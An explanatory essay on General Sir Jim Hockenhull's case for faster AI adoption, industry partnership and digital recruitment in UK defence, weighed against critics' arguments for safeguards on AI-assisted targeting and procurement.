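# General Sir Jim Hockenhull's call for faster AI adoption and industry partnership in UK defence

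## Hockenhull's career and how Britain buys military technology

General Sir Jim Hockenhull is a retired British Army intelligence officer who, until March 2026, led the command responsible for the armed forces' cyber, intelligence and special forces work. In speeches and interviews he argued that British defence must learn and adopt new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), faster than Russia and China do. He said this would require closer help from commercial firms and a new way of recruiting digital specialists. His posts gave the argument weight, because he had studied Russia's plans in the run-up to the war in Ukraine and then commanded many of the people who would have to use whatever Britain bought.

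### From the Intelligence Corps to Strategic Command

In 1986 Hockenhull joined the Intelligence Corps, the part of the army that collects and analyses information about opponents. He deployed to Northern Ireland many times, taught at the US Army's staff college in Kansas and headed campaign planning at the coalition headquarters in Iraq. In December 2018 he became Chief of Defence Intelligence, in charge of the intelligence arm of the Ministry of Defence (MOD), the department that runs and equips the armed forces.

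He is best known for proposing, in that job, that Britain declassify what it knew of Russia's plan to invade Ukraine. In a 2026 interview, The Record's *Britain’s next war won’t be an away game*, he recalled that only Ben Wallace, the Defence Secretary, agreed with him. On 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion, the ministry published the routes it expected Russian forces to take. A dedicated team then went through classified reports to work out what the ministry could release without exposing its sources. Hockenhull concedes that his analysts understood Russia's intentions better than they understood how Ukraine would fight. He also concluded from the experience that when bureaucracies consider risky ideas, "people tend not to say yes or no to anything" and instead ask more questions until the idea is dropped.

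Wallace announced Hockenhull's promotion in April 2022, and Hockenhull took over Strategic Command that May. The Ministry of Defence's *Lieutenant General Sir James Hockenhull appointed new Commander United Kingdom Strategic Command* quotes him on the need to "deliver real change at pace". The ministry wanted the command to become its "integrator", roughly the body that gets the navy, army and air force to work as one.

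The Ministry of Defence reshaped Strategic Command into Cyber and Specialist Operations Command (CSOC) on 1 September 2025, according to its announcement that day, *Cyber & Specialist Operations Command*. Hockenhull stayed on as CSOC's first commander. General Sir Rob Magowan, a Royal Marine, succeeded him in March 2026, and Hockenhull left the army on 24 June.

### What the command does, and its part in AI

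CSOC is a fourth military command alongside the Royal Navy, the Army and the Royal Air Force. It has over 26,000 people, only some of them cyber operators, at 130 sites from a headquarters at Northwood, on the edge of London, to the Falkland Islands. Cyber & Specialist Operations Command's *About this blog* lists the command's organisations, including the special forces, Defence Intelligence, the medical services, the Defence Academy and the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which commands joint military operations. It also lists the National Cyber Force, which the ministry runs with the intelligence agencies to disrupt opponents through cyberspace.

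The command's work is varied. A post by Cyber & Specialist Operations Command (2025) on its first hundred days covers both the planning for an aircraft carrier group's deployment and a speech-interpreting app that works offline and lets medics talk to patients in the patients' own language.

In AI the command had a narrower job. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) came out on 15 June 2022, within weeks of Hockenhull's arrival. By AI the ministry meant a broad group of technologies with which machines can do work that would otherwise take human thought, often by picking up the method from data. It set itself four objectives:

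- make the organisation ready for AI, through skills, data and computing power;
- adopt AI "at pace and scale";
- strengthen the British firms and universities that develop AI for defence;
- shape how the technology develops internationally.

The strategy also separated "AI Now" from "AI Next". AI Now covered mature techniques that the ministry could roll out quickly in areas such as logistics, maintenance and the analysis of surveillance data, while AI Next covered research on future systems. In an early trial of the AI Now kind, in May 2021, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used a machine-learning tool that processed data about terrain and surroundings to help them plan. The Ministry of Defence reported that the tool cut planning time significantly and produced plans as good as the human team's or better, but it gave no figures.

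Several parts of defence shared responsibility for AI. Head Office set policy, the services and business units were to do most of the delivery, and Strategic Command had to make AI-enabled equipment work together across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. A policy office, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, dealt with questions such as ethics and acceptable risk. The Defence AI Centre, which began work in April 2022, handled technical matters. It drew on expertise from the ministry's digital organisation (Defence Digital), research laboratory and equipment buyers. Its job was to champion AI across defence, coordinate projects and help them grow, and provide shared data services and advice.

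The ministry has since renamed Defence Digital and moved it into the National Armaments Director Group, which it set up in March 2025 to bring buying, research and logistics under one head. The group's digital chief is also responsible for developing the Defence AI Centre, according to the Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer* (2026). So in his last months in command, Hockenhull was pressing for faster adoption largely as a customer, since his people would use the systems while other parts of the ministry ran the AI centre and signed most of the contracts.

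### How an ordinary purchase works

The armed forces mostly do not buy their own equipment. According to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *It is broke — and it’s time to fix it* (2023), an arm's-length body called Defence Equipment and Support managed the majority of purchases, with separate organisations for submarines and for digital systems. (Defence Equipment and Support has since joined the National Armaments Director Group too.)

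Before the Ministry of Defence awards a large contract, the project passes through a series of business cases. The ministry adopted this system from the Treasury in April 2020. Trevor Taylor explains it in *The UK Ministry of Defence's Adoption of the Government-Wide System*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank.

1. The navy and the ministry agree a requirement: what the ship must do, against which threats, and how many they need.
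2. The project's sponsors write a strategic outline case. They explain why the ministry needs the ship and what would follow from carrying on without it. They must also look beyond the hull, because the ministry counts eight elements in any usable capability: training, equipment, people, infrastructure, doctrine, organisation, information and logistics.
3. If the approving officials agree, the team studies the options and comes back with an outline business case. Every business case covers the same five matters in increasing depth, namely the strategic reason for the project, its economic value, how the ministry will buy it, whether the ministry can afford it and who will manage it.
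4. The ministry invites firms to compete and compares their bids. Where it has only one realistic supplier, as with nuclear submarines, it negotiates under special regulations for single-source contracts.
5. The team writes a full business case around the chosen supplier and price. Here it has to give cost estimates at 10, 50 and 90 per cent confidence, which amounts to a hopeful figure, a middling one and a cautious one. Approval at this point leads straight to signing the contract.
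6. The supplier builds the ship, and the ministry tests it against the requirement before accepting it into service.

*The Acquisition Lifecycle* (2024), from the Ministry of Defence, divides the life of equipment into six phases: concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, service and disposal. Approval points generally come before and after assessment. The progression is "typically linear", although the guidance allows for revising earlier work.

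This approach makes sense for a frigate. Changing a warship's design after construction has begun is expensive, the navy will keep the ship for decades, and a government about to commit that much money wants better information at each gate than it had at the last. But even for warships, the method works less well than intended. Taylor points out that in 2020, 22 years after the ministry launched its aircraft carrier programme, the National Audit Office found that the ministry still lacked a confident understanding of what the carriers would cost.

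Software fits the sequence much worse, first because the process takes so long. Grace Cassy, who worked on the government's 2025 defence review, writes in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) that procurement takes an average of 6.5 years for projects worth more than £20 million. That average covers projects of every kind, not just software. But a program updated every three months would go through 26 versions in that time, and a requirement written at the start would describe a product that is no longer sold.

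Business cases are a separate problem because they require teams to forecast costs and benefits over years. A team can attempt this for a ship with a known crew and a planned refit schedule. But Cassy says a sensor or drone may go out of date within months, or fail to support a ten-year value-for-money statement, without anyone having made a mistake. Approvers would have to change how they judge whether a purchase is sound.

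Software is also harder to accept into service than a ship. The navy can put a finished frigate through trials and take it over, but software development continues after delivery, so a test of one version is only partial evidence about the next. AI makes this harder because a system may go on learning once it is in use. The Ministry of Defence recognised this in 2022 when it called for testing throughout a system's life, but it also wanted some new algorithms ready within hours. These aims are in tension, and much of the disagreement over safeguards is about how far anyone can satisfy both.

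The length of the process also affects who bids. A large manufacturer can pay a sales team for six years without a contract, but a start-up usually can't, and many of the firms that write new software are start-ups. According to RUSI's *Procurement Reform Starts with Requirement Formulation and the Supply Chain*, the average timeline and the burden of the rules shut out a large proportion of the companies that defence would benefit from dealing with.

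The ministry already knew all this. An older paper, Niteworks' *Continuous Capability Evolution*, proposed a shorter cycle for fast-changing, off-the-shelf products, especially information technology. Its central idea was to bring together trying out a concept and integrating the finished system, which normally happen at opposite ends of a project, so that lessons from operations could go into the next version quickly.

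Britain also has a faster way to buy equipment, which it has used in wartime. Professor John Louth told the House of Commons Defence Committee that urgent purchases for Afghanistan had gone "pretty well" when the equipment already existed, in a storeroom or on a production line, and that the ministry had even managed to have some of it modified. Unlike a new class of frigate, much commercial software already exists, which helps explain why an argument about speed so readily becomes one about working with commercial firms.

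### The defence review and the spending plan

The rest of the debate draws on two government documents. The first, the Strategic Defence Review (SDR) of June 2025, is a ten-year plan for the armed forces. Its stated aim is for Britain to be "a leading tech-enabled defence power" by 2035. Among other things, the reviewers wanted 10 per cent of the equipment budget set aside for novel technology and a three-month timescale for buying software and drones. They also wanted a Digital Targeting Web, a set of linked networks, data and software that would pass target information between any sensor and any weapon.

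The Defence Investment Plan (DIP) funds the review's recommendations. A minister had told BFBS Forces News to expect it by Christmas 2025 (*Defence Investment Plan has been delayed*), but the Ministry of Defence published the *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) on 30 June 2026, six days after Hockenhull's retirement. It covers £298 billion of spending over four years, with annual spending rising from £68.3 billion in 2026/27 to £79.1 billion in 2029/30. About £125 billion is capital, the category that includes equipment. The plan adds £15 billion to what the Treasury had agreed a year earlier. In his statement to Parliament that day, *Defence Investment Plan*, Defence Secretary Dan Jarvis said most of the extra money would go on day-to-day costs such as training and keeping ships and aircraft available.

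Programmes explicitly labelled as AI account for a small share of the spending. The Ministry of Defence lists four, together worth £300 million over the four years: a new taskforce to get AI to the front line quickly, decision-support software, tools for army commanders and the analysis of underwater surveillance data. Total AI spending is larger and harder to calculate, because the £1.8 billion Digital Targeting Web and many of the drone projects also use AI. In a separate breakdown of spending on novel technology, "AI and autonomy" grows from £380 million in the first year to £1.3 billion in the last.

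The ministry describes all these sums as indicative. Individual programmes still need approval and a contract, and ministers may delay, rescope or cancel them. Keir Starmer's Labour government, which produced both the review and the plan, left office later in 2026.

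## His case for speed, industry partnership and digital skills

Hockenhull was pressing for speed almost five years before the Strategic Defence Review made it government policy. He never set out the whole argument in one place, but his speeches and interviews between 2020 and 2025 add up to roughly this:

1. Russia and China are investing in AI and other new technologies, and they act without the legal and bureaucratic limits that Britain accepts.
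2. In a war, the side that learns and adapts fastest wins.
3. Britain should therefore compare its pace with its opponents' pace. Beating its own past record is not enough.
4. So delay is itself a risk, and officials should weigh it against the risks of acting.

Someone can accept all four points and still decide that a particular system needs another year of testing. Hockenhull complained that officials pay too little attention to the consequences of waiting. AI is a smaller part of his argument than the first point suggests. In most of the speeches, he gave it a few sentences and spent much longer on cyber defence, intelligence, data and people.

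### Rivals and their freedom to act

In September 2020, as Chief of Defence Intelligence, Hockenhull gave the first media briefing held at his organisation's base in Cambridgeshire. He said Britain had watched its adversaries "invest in Artificial Intelligence, machine learning and other ground-breaking technologies" while also strengthening older methods of gaining influence. He cited Salisbury, where Russian agents used a nerve agent in 2018, as proof that hostile states will take "incredible risks". The Ministry of Defence's write-up, *Chief of Defence Intelligence comments on threats the UK will face*, also describes adversaries "who do not play by the rules", but that phrase is the ministry's.

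He made the point himself three years later, at a London conference run by the security company Recorded Future. According to The Record's *UK National Cyber Force operations to become 'more embedded' with policing* (2023), he said that adversaries had "asymmetric advantages" because they don't have to obey the law or respect international norms. He wanted Britain to find "our own asymmetry", and suggested the National Cyber Force and closer work with the technology industry. This connected his case for speed to his case for partnership, because a country that won't copy its opponents' methods needs some other advantage, and Britain and its allies have a large commercial technology sector to draw on.

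By September 2025 he was talking mainly about speed. In his *DSEI 2025 Keynote Speech*, given at a London arms fair, he said the test was "whether we are going faster than our adversaries". He called them "agile, resourceful, and unconstrained by bureaucracy", and said they were quicker and more adaptable than at any time since the Cold War ended.

He offered no measure of this, such as how long Russia or China takes to buy software or how many AI systems either has in service. The figures he gave were about attacks. In the *DSEI 2023 Keynote* he reported over 6 million attacks on ministry networks in the previous year, and in 2025 he spoke of more than 90,000 attempts by Russian-speaking actors to get into military systems over two years. Those figures show that opponents are persistent, but they don't measure how quickly an opponent turns an idea into working equipment.

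He came closest to describing a specific gap when discussing electronic warfare, which includes jamming the radio signals that drones and guided weapons depend on. In a February 2024 speech, *Leading the cyber and electromagnetic domain*, he said Russia had roughly one major jamming or sensing system for every 10 kilometres of front line in Ukraine. He said Britain had moved away from electronic warfare during twenty years of campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan. This is a real difference, but in quantity and priorities more than speed.

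The claim that Britain's rivals are "unconstrained by bureaucracy" is also hard to take literally. In his interview with The Record after he left the army, Hockenhull recalled an assessment that his analysts wrote roughly a week before the 2022 invasion. It listed weak Russian logistics, poor coordination between land and air forces, doubtful morale and badly trained conscripts. Those weaknesses do not suggest a nimble organisation, although the Russian army may have learned from three more years of war by 2025. In the same interview, he described the rivals' advantage differently. He said he sometimes admired how they use every part of the state in one continuous campaign, while Britain keeps reorganising its government, sets budgets for four years at most and moves its senior people on. If he is right, Britain's problem is partly a lack of persistence, which faster buying alone would not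 fix.

His earliest comparison, between defence and private companies, was easier to check. In a keynote reported in Monch's *OSINT, AI, Machine Learning* (2021), he said "we talk a good game" on AI and cloud computing, but that defence, with limited exceptions, had got nowhere near exploiting them. Many people in the audience worked for technology suppliers and could judge that for themselves. However, being well behind commercial firms would not necessarily put an armed force behind Russia.

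### Learning from Ukraine

In a talk to RUSI members on 7 November 2022, *How open-source intelligence has shaped the Russia-Ukraine war*, Hockenhull explained why speed should decide wars. He described fighting as a four-stage cycle in which a force senses and understands its surroundings, decides and organises what to do, acts, and then learns from the result and adapts. The aim is to complete the cycle before the opponent does, and he said "whoever learns fastest is going to win".

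He drew his evidence from Ukraine, where he said much of the digital capability came from commercial services rather than traditional military equipment. Commercial satellites let Ukrainian forces watch a much larger area. Commercial software, sometimes combined with AI, helped them act sooner. Commercial networks carried information when the enemy jammed military radios, and Hockenhull thought these networks were robust because their owners have to keep customers connected.

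Ukrainian civilians also used standardised chatbots to report the location of Russian units, so analysts could compare many accounts of the same event instead of guessing whether a single one was accurate. At the 2023 conference, Hockenhull added that people photographed incoming missiles on their phones and sent the pictures in. Analysts could use these to estimate a missile's path and warn places further along it. He acknowledged that turning citizens into sensors raises ethical problems, but he thought the Ukrainian public had accepted this in a war for national survival.

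Sir Alex Younger, a former head of MI6, challenged him at that conference. Younger had once told the National Security Council that Britain stayed safe by innovating faster than its opponents, but the war in Ukraine was then a "very 1914-style war" that seemed to depend on who had more artillery shells. Hockenhull agreed that it looked like a struggle of attrition on the surface. But he said that adaptation had done much to sustain Ukraine, and he expected clever targeting and new uses of technology to break the deadlock eventually. He pointed out that Ukraine had put a Russian submarine out of action despite having barely any navy.

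This is a decent answer, but it weakens the slogan. Hockenhull credited Ukrainian bravery and Western supplies as well as adaptation, and he said in 2024 that cyber operations alone are "rarely decisive". His claim is more convincing if it means that faster learning gives one side the advantage when both have soldiers and ammunition.

Learning quickly is also different from buying quickly. The head of the armed forces made a similar case about AI in June 2026, in the *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week*, but he said victory would go to the side that spreads and adopts technology faster, where Hockenhull had said "learns" in 2022. A force could rush a poor system into service and learn little from it, especially if nobody records when it fails. If the aim is to learn faster, as Hockenhull argued, testing can be part of going faster.

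### The cost of not moving fast enough

In his best-known remark about delay, near the end of the same 2022 talk, Hockenhull wanted officials to concentrate more on "the opportunity cost of not moving fast enough" and less on "making sure we always comply with legislative policy". The opportunity cost here was the understanding that analysts would miss while they waited for permission.

His subject was open-source intelligence, drawn from public or commercially available information such as social media posts and satellite pictures. He thought his profession relied far too heavily on secrets. In the 2021 keynote he had said that highly classified material was perhaps a fifth of the information he needed. Ripley (2021), in *UK to deploy more intelligence personnel to monitor Russia and China*, reported that a shift towards open sources was part of a wider overhaul of how Defence Intelligence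 warns ministers about crises. A year later Hockenhull estimated that open sources supplied only about 20 per cent of the information used in current work. He wanted to reverse the proportions, so that analysts would build their general picture from open sources and then add secret intelligence.

Delay is a serious problem in this kind of work, because a satellite picture of a tank column loses much of its value once the column has moved. Going too fast will usually do less harm than it would with a weapon, although collecting people's posts and photographs can still invade their privacy.

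Even so, the remark was imprecise for someone in his position. "Legislative policy" could mean Acts of Parliament or the ministry's own internal rules, and he did not say which he meant. Ministers can change an internal rule fairly easily, but officials can't ignore a law just because it slows them down. Nothing else in the talk suggests that he wanted anyone to break the law. He then asked for new financial freedoms, different partnerships and a different approach to staff, all of which a government could grant lawfully.

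Hockenhull's account of the decision to publish Russia's invasion plan shows the same reasoning. When colleagues worried that going public would expose Britain to a large Russian information campaign, he replied that Britain was already the target of one. Others feared that sending weapons to Ukraine would provoke Russia, but he thought this made little sense when Russia was going to invade anyway. In both cases he compared the risk of acting with what would probably happen if Britain did nothing, while his colleagues compared it with a safe situation that no longer existed.

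But he could argue like this because he was sure the invasion was coming. He said that people who were less convinced "had a different risk calculus". With a new piece of software, officials seldom know the consequences of waiting. They may lose a battle, or the delay may do no harm because a better product comes out six months later. Hockenhull's reasoning still applies, but it leads to a much less definite answer.

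### What he wanted from companies

Hockenhull made several requests of industry, most of them in 2023. He asked firms to "meet us halfway" in building forces whose systems work together. A new team in Strategic Command, the Integration Design Authority, would draw up a blueprint for common systems and set the standards for exchanging information. Companies would help develop those standards and then build to them.

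Shared standards matter because he wanted a sensor in one service to be able to direct a weapon in another. If every supplier has its own data format, the ministry has to pay for a connection between each pair of systems or keep buying from the same firm. He said vendor lock-in, where changing supplier would be too costly or difficult, would undermine the whole effort, and so would the lack of any guarantee that suppliers would keep supporting their products during a war. He also asked firms not to "lock down our data or indeed yours". In 2025 he applied the same thinking to the Digital Targeting Web, telling companies that no single supplier would provide it.

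In 2024 he went further and said that the cyber work he was responsible for could not succeed through "a traditional, transactional, contractual set of relationships". Under an ordinary contract, for example, a firm might finish its job by delivering a jamming-resistant radio that meets the specification. Under the arrangement he seemed to have in mind, the firm's engineers would hear from the soldiers using the radio, see how the enemy was jamming it and send out a fix, then do the same again a few weeks later. In 2025 he called this "joint cycles of innovation". He also wanted companies to take over routine tasks they could do better, so that military staff could spend more time on operations.

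The government would have to change as well. In the 2022 talk he asked for "different financial freedoms" so that defence could deal more flexibly with companies and open-source researchers, and he said defence should stop assuming that it must build every capability in-house. In 2023 he said defence did not lack money, since it would soon have more than £50 billion a year, but had to become more effective with what it had.

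Hockenhull said less about why companies would agree. He appealed to shared security and to the prospect of selling a successful product across all of defence. That might persuade a small company trying to enter the market, but it offers less to an established supplier whose customers already can't leave. Lock-in is profitable for suppliers, and exclusive data can be worth more than the product that collected it. Looser relationships also carry risks for the government, because contracts can be slow and rigid but are how a ministry makes suppliers deliver, and closeness to a favoured firm could itself turn into dependence.

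One deal he supported shows the problem. Days after his 2025 keynote, Google Cloud (2025) announced a £400 million contract to provide the ministry with a "sovereign" cloud, meaning computing services designed to keep sensitive data under British control. Government Transformation's *MOD strikes £400m Google Cloud deal to strengthen defence and data security* quotes Hockenhull calling it a "critical component" of the ministry's digital plans and praising the security and resilience it would bring. The deal gave the ministry what he had been asking for, quick access to technology it would struggle to build itself, but it also tied sensitive work to one large American company. Whether that amounts to lock-in depends on how easily the ministry could move its data and software elsewhere, which his comments on the deal did not address.

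### The battle for digital talent

Hockenhull said at RUSI on 15 February 2024 that people and skills were his greatest worry in cyber and electronic warfare. He was speaking at the launch of a series of talks on the military profession. He said the first battle of the next war would be for talent, particularly digital talent, and that "we are losing that battle". He presented this as his own assessment and gave no vacancy or resignation figures. He attributed the problem to a national shortage of people with these skills, only some of whom would ever consider working for the armed forces or the civil service.

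He therefore proposed a different kind of career. Defence would, for example, sponsor a 17-year-old studying maths and computing through the sixth form, the last two years of school. She would then join up and complete her cyber training before going to the army, navy, air force or civil service, with what Hockenhull called "some sort of sorting hat" to help decide which. While working in cyber defence, offensive cyber or electronic warfare, she would take a degree through an apprenticeship, avoiding student loans. Her pay would depend on her skills rather than her rank.

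Hockenhull expected most of these recruits to leave by 25. He wanted them to take jobs in industry, stay in the reserves and perhaps come back later at a higher rank. The armed forces normally promote their senior officers from within, but he could easily imagine a senior cyber commander who had spent years in a technology company, though he agreed that it was hard to imagine hiring someone from business to command an armoured brigade.

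Hockenhull's plan is attractive because the armed forces can't easily stop skilled young people from leaving for better-paid jobs. Under the plan, the ministry would still have them as reservists, and some would return with experience it could not have given them. Companies would gain trained staff, and in exchange he wanted their representatives to appear with him before sixth-formers and recommend this route into the industry.

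The plan also has drawbacks he did not discuss. The ministry would pay to train people and then lose most of them within a few years, just as they were becoming useful. Firms would have to release their reservists in a crisis, when they might need the same people to defend their own networks. Officers who had stayed in uniform might dislike seeing former colleagues return to positions above theirs.

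In 2023 Hockenhull announced 100 bursaries for students in Lancashire, near the National Cyber Force's planned new home, and said he hoped to offer thousands. The armed forces later opened a direct route into cyber jobs. Hockenhull told The Record that under the traditional army route, recruits could spend four to seven years on training, language courses and a first posting before they reached the work that had attracted them. Pay has also moved closer to what he wanted, with the ministry's *Cyber direct entry scheme* offering up to £25,000 in skills pay on top of a starting salary of more than £40,000.

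### Where he thought speed should stop

Hockenhull warned repeatedly that people find whatever lessons they want in the war in Ukraine. In 2022 he said that confirmation bias had affected some of the lessons people were drawing, and in 2024 he joked that "if you screw up your eyes tightly enough" you can learn any lesson at all. He meant people who use the war to argue that they need more of something. The warning also applies to him, since he ran the military's cyber and intelligence work and concluded from Ukraine that information, adaptation and technology partnerships mattered most. He may still be right, but his role is a reason to want evidence from outside his command.

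He was also cautious about open sources. The online community had done remarkable work, he said, but it sometimes followed stories that turned out to be false. It was good at establishing what was happening, where and when, but much weaker at explaining why or predicting what would come next. He left open how much of the checking machines should do.

Hockenhull's firmest statement on AI concerned decisions that could kill people. Forces News' *UK must 'exploit' AI opportunities whilst remaining morally sound* reports an interview from about late January 2024 (a photograph in *Sir Jim Hockenhull*, its profile based on the same conversation, dates from 25 January). He said AI was helping analysts identify targets with more "pace and accuracy". But he said anyone making a decision that could kill people needs to be sure it is accurate and proper, so the armed forces must "understand how the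 AI is working" when they use it in such decisions. He called moral and ethical use "fundamentally important".

How restrictive this rule is depends on what Hockenhull meant by "understand", which he did not specify. If a commander must be able to work out why a system picked out one vehicle and ignored another, the rule would exclude many modern AI systems, because even their designers often can't explain a particular output. If the commander only needs to know how often and in what conditions the system makes mistakes, good testing might be enough.

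He returned to the problem in 2026 when he discussed sharing target information among allies. If another country's system warned of an incoming missile, a British officer might have to take potentially lethal action based on that warning, with "no time for a second check". Hockenhull said that Britain already accepts this with some close partners and will have to accept it on a much larger scale. The allies would have to do any checking before the emergency, when they decide whose data and procedures to trust.

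## The case for safeguards before speed

Although Hockenhull complained that officials ignore the downsides of waiting, several researchers, journalists and campaigners think ministers overlook the risks to Britain of moving too fast. These critics are responding to the British policy he agreed with, as ministers developed it in 2025 and 2026, and do not single him out by name, so some of their objections have little to do with anything he said.

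Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for safeguards without opposing military AI. They accept that it speeds up decisions and frees staff for harder work, and that a small force can hold its own with cheap, precise weapons, but they worry about how quickly Britain is making new commitments. On 24 August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Four weeks later he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use the technology. They warn that without such safeguards, rapid investment "may undermine the security it is supposed to deliver".

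### Human control of targeting

An AI targeting tool combines satellite pictures, drone video and other data into a list of likely targets, and an officer has to reject the bad ones. But the tool can add targets much faster than anyone can investigate them, and it may show her little of the evidence behind its conclusions. Checking each target properly slows down a system that the army bought for its speed. If she skips those checks, she is approving targets on trust, even though a human still formally makes every decision.

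LASR, a British laboratory for AI security, says in *Human in the loop (HITL)* that human approval may not work for more independent systems because people cannot respond quickly enough. Removing bias from the software would not be enough either, because the people using it must also be in a position to exercise judgement, as Perry World House points out in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*.

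A witness told the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems that the main hazard lay in "maintaining control", meaning ensuring that a system acts only for the purpose people have set for it. In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee asked the government to build human control into every stage of a system's life, from design to use.

The critics' main example is the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, during the 2026 war. Cole and Wilkinson write that the American strike allegedly relied on out-of-date data, that an algorithm reportedly identified the target, and that the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a potential war crime. The campaign group Drone Wars UK, in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, quotes a Bloomberg investigation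 which found that planners had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets in days, when the same work had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

One team working around the clock for four days would have had about six minutes for each target. That is enough time to confirm that a building stands where the file puts it, but probably not to discover that its use has changed since the file was written, because the reviewer would have to look for newer information she hadn't been given.

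The Minab strike is stronger evidence against haste than against AI. Rushed planners with an outdated database could have hit the same school without AI, and a better system might have checked the file against recent images and flagged the mismatch. But the strike does show a human check failing under the conditions the critics describe.

Supporters of these tools often say that they make strikes more accurate as well as faster, and Hockenhull said AI was helping analysts with both. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked at early American use of targeting AI in Somalia. She found that harm to civilians increased, and found no evidence that the AI reduced it. The increase could have other causes, such as a change in where or how often American forces attacked. Even so, the finding counts against assuming that targeting AI automatically makes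 strikes safer for civilians.

In Britain the argument centres on ASGARD, an army programme that uses AI to support targeting decisions. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* concedes that such a system may find tanks on an open plain in a controlled exercise, but most wars are fought in and around towns. When the same group compiled a list of military AI programmes for *Killing By Code*, the Ministry of Defence refused to give any details of three Royal Air Force projects, Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. There may be good security reasons for the refusal, but it means the public cannot tell whether the projects are related to targeting.

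In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), Iain Overton, who writes for the charity Action on Armed Violence, objects to this secrecy, to weak safeguards and to reliance on contractors. In his November follow-up, *Autonomous military targeting*, he also criticises the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. This is the most awkward point for Hockenhull, because his theory of war depends on a force learning from the results of what it does. If the ministry keeps no proper record of the civilians its strikes hurt, it cannot find out whether AI-recommended strikes go wrong more often than others.

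Ministers reply that Britain already insists on responsible use. In October 2026 a Conservative MP asked how the government was working with other countries to regulate military AI. Uma Kumaran answered for the Foreign Office that Britain promotes "safe, legal and ethical" development and use, co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on the subject and works with NATO on its approach, but she mentioned no binding limit (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). Since 2022, the defence ministry's policy has called for "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets, which can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand.

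City AM's *UK defence chief* quotes Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, on keeping pace with the most advanced AI: "If we don't, we'll lose." If he is right, avoiding these tools could also lead to deaths.

None of this gives the officer more time. Hockenhull's rule is that forces must understand how an AI works before they use it in decisions that could kill. That is more demanding than the ministers' language, but an officer who understands a system well may still have only six minutes. A rule aimed at this problem might limit how many recommendations one person may approve in an hour, or require the software to show how old its data is.

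### The missile that leaves no time to check

Hockenhull's example of an inbound missile, with no time to check an ally's warning, supports putting speed first. He told The Record that relatively few missiles had at times overwhelmed British defences in the Falklands in 1982, and that armies in Ukraine and the Middle East now fire far more. He wanted a Royal Navy system to be able to detect a threat that a Dutch aircraft then destroys.

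He was talking about trust between allies, not an AI recommendation. But the British officer is in much the same position in both cases, because she has to act on a conclusion she can't examine.

The argument for human control fails here if control means a person reviewing each shot, because a crew that stopped to deliberate could lose the ship. Requiring such review would also go against long-standing practice. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told the Lords committee that air defences operating within set limits have protected British forces from fast attacks for decades. One of his examples is Phalanx, a gun that can track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. People control such a weapon beforehand by deciding where it may operate, what it may shoot at and when to switch it on. This works fairly well because the task is narrow. An object flying very fast at a warship is rarely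 civilian, and a mistaken shot usually only wastes ammunition.

In March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery near the Iraqi border shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both crew, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The operators had very little time to decide whether to fire. Before Britain relies on an ally's warnings, the two countries need to test how each identifies friendly aircraft, agree what each may fire at and decide who can switch off the link between their systems.

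His example also conflates shooting down a missile, which rarely kills anyone, with striking its launcher, which may well kill people. The strike is less urgent because it can't stop the missile already in the air, though the launcher might fire again or drive away. No missile was coming from the school in Minab, and planners chose how many targets to approve and how many days to spend on them.

The Digital Targeting Web could serve both missile defence and planned strikes. According to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the Strategic Defence Review, told MPs that he would rather call it a "digital kill web" and that it amounts to "the architecture of command and control now". If one network handles both, the habits of missile defence could easily spread to planned strikes. Hockenhull's example justifies acting without a second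 check when seconds matter, but not when the target is a building that will still be there next week.

### Why buying AI is different

Even a commander with plenty of time needs a system that works, and a successful trial is weaker evidence that an AI system will work than that a lorry will. Di Cooke explains why in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

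An AI system can become less accurate without anyone changing it, as the world comes to differ from the data it learned from. For example, software trained to recognise Russian vehicles from summer pictures could begin to miss them by winter, once crews have welded metal cages to their turrets as protection against drones. The software would keep producing answers in the same format, with no obvious sign of the problem. Cooke warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use, and she cites research suggesting that the risk grows as models become more advanced.

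The ministry needs the right to repair the model. Retraining requires the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The ministry's standard contract conditions cover patents, designs and technical documents, but do not properly cover training data or weights. Even if the ministry owns every computer the software runs on, it may therefore have to pay the original supplier's price to have the model retrained to account for the cages.

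The ministry must also be able to tell good evidence from bad, because a supplier can truthfully report 95 per cent accuracy on test pictures that look nothing like the battlefield. Cooke cites a 2025 inquiry by the Commons Defence Committee, which found that AI expertise had limited influence on decisions about what to buy. She wants basic AI training for all procurement staff because suppliers increasingly put AI inside products they sell for other purposes.

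The ministry answers its critics with JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, which is better than their talk of weak safeguards would suggest. Under the directive, teams must rate each system's risk on a five-level scale and define the conditions in which it is meant to work. They then test it across those conditions, at their edges and with inputs it was never meant to handle. Once the system is in use, they must monitor its performance "at an appropriate rate" and renew the evidence that it works as intended whenever someone modifies the model. Contracts "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models. The ministry has also launched an AI Model Arena, which tests products in realistic missions, including against an opponent trying to fool them.

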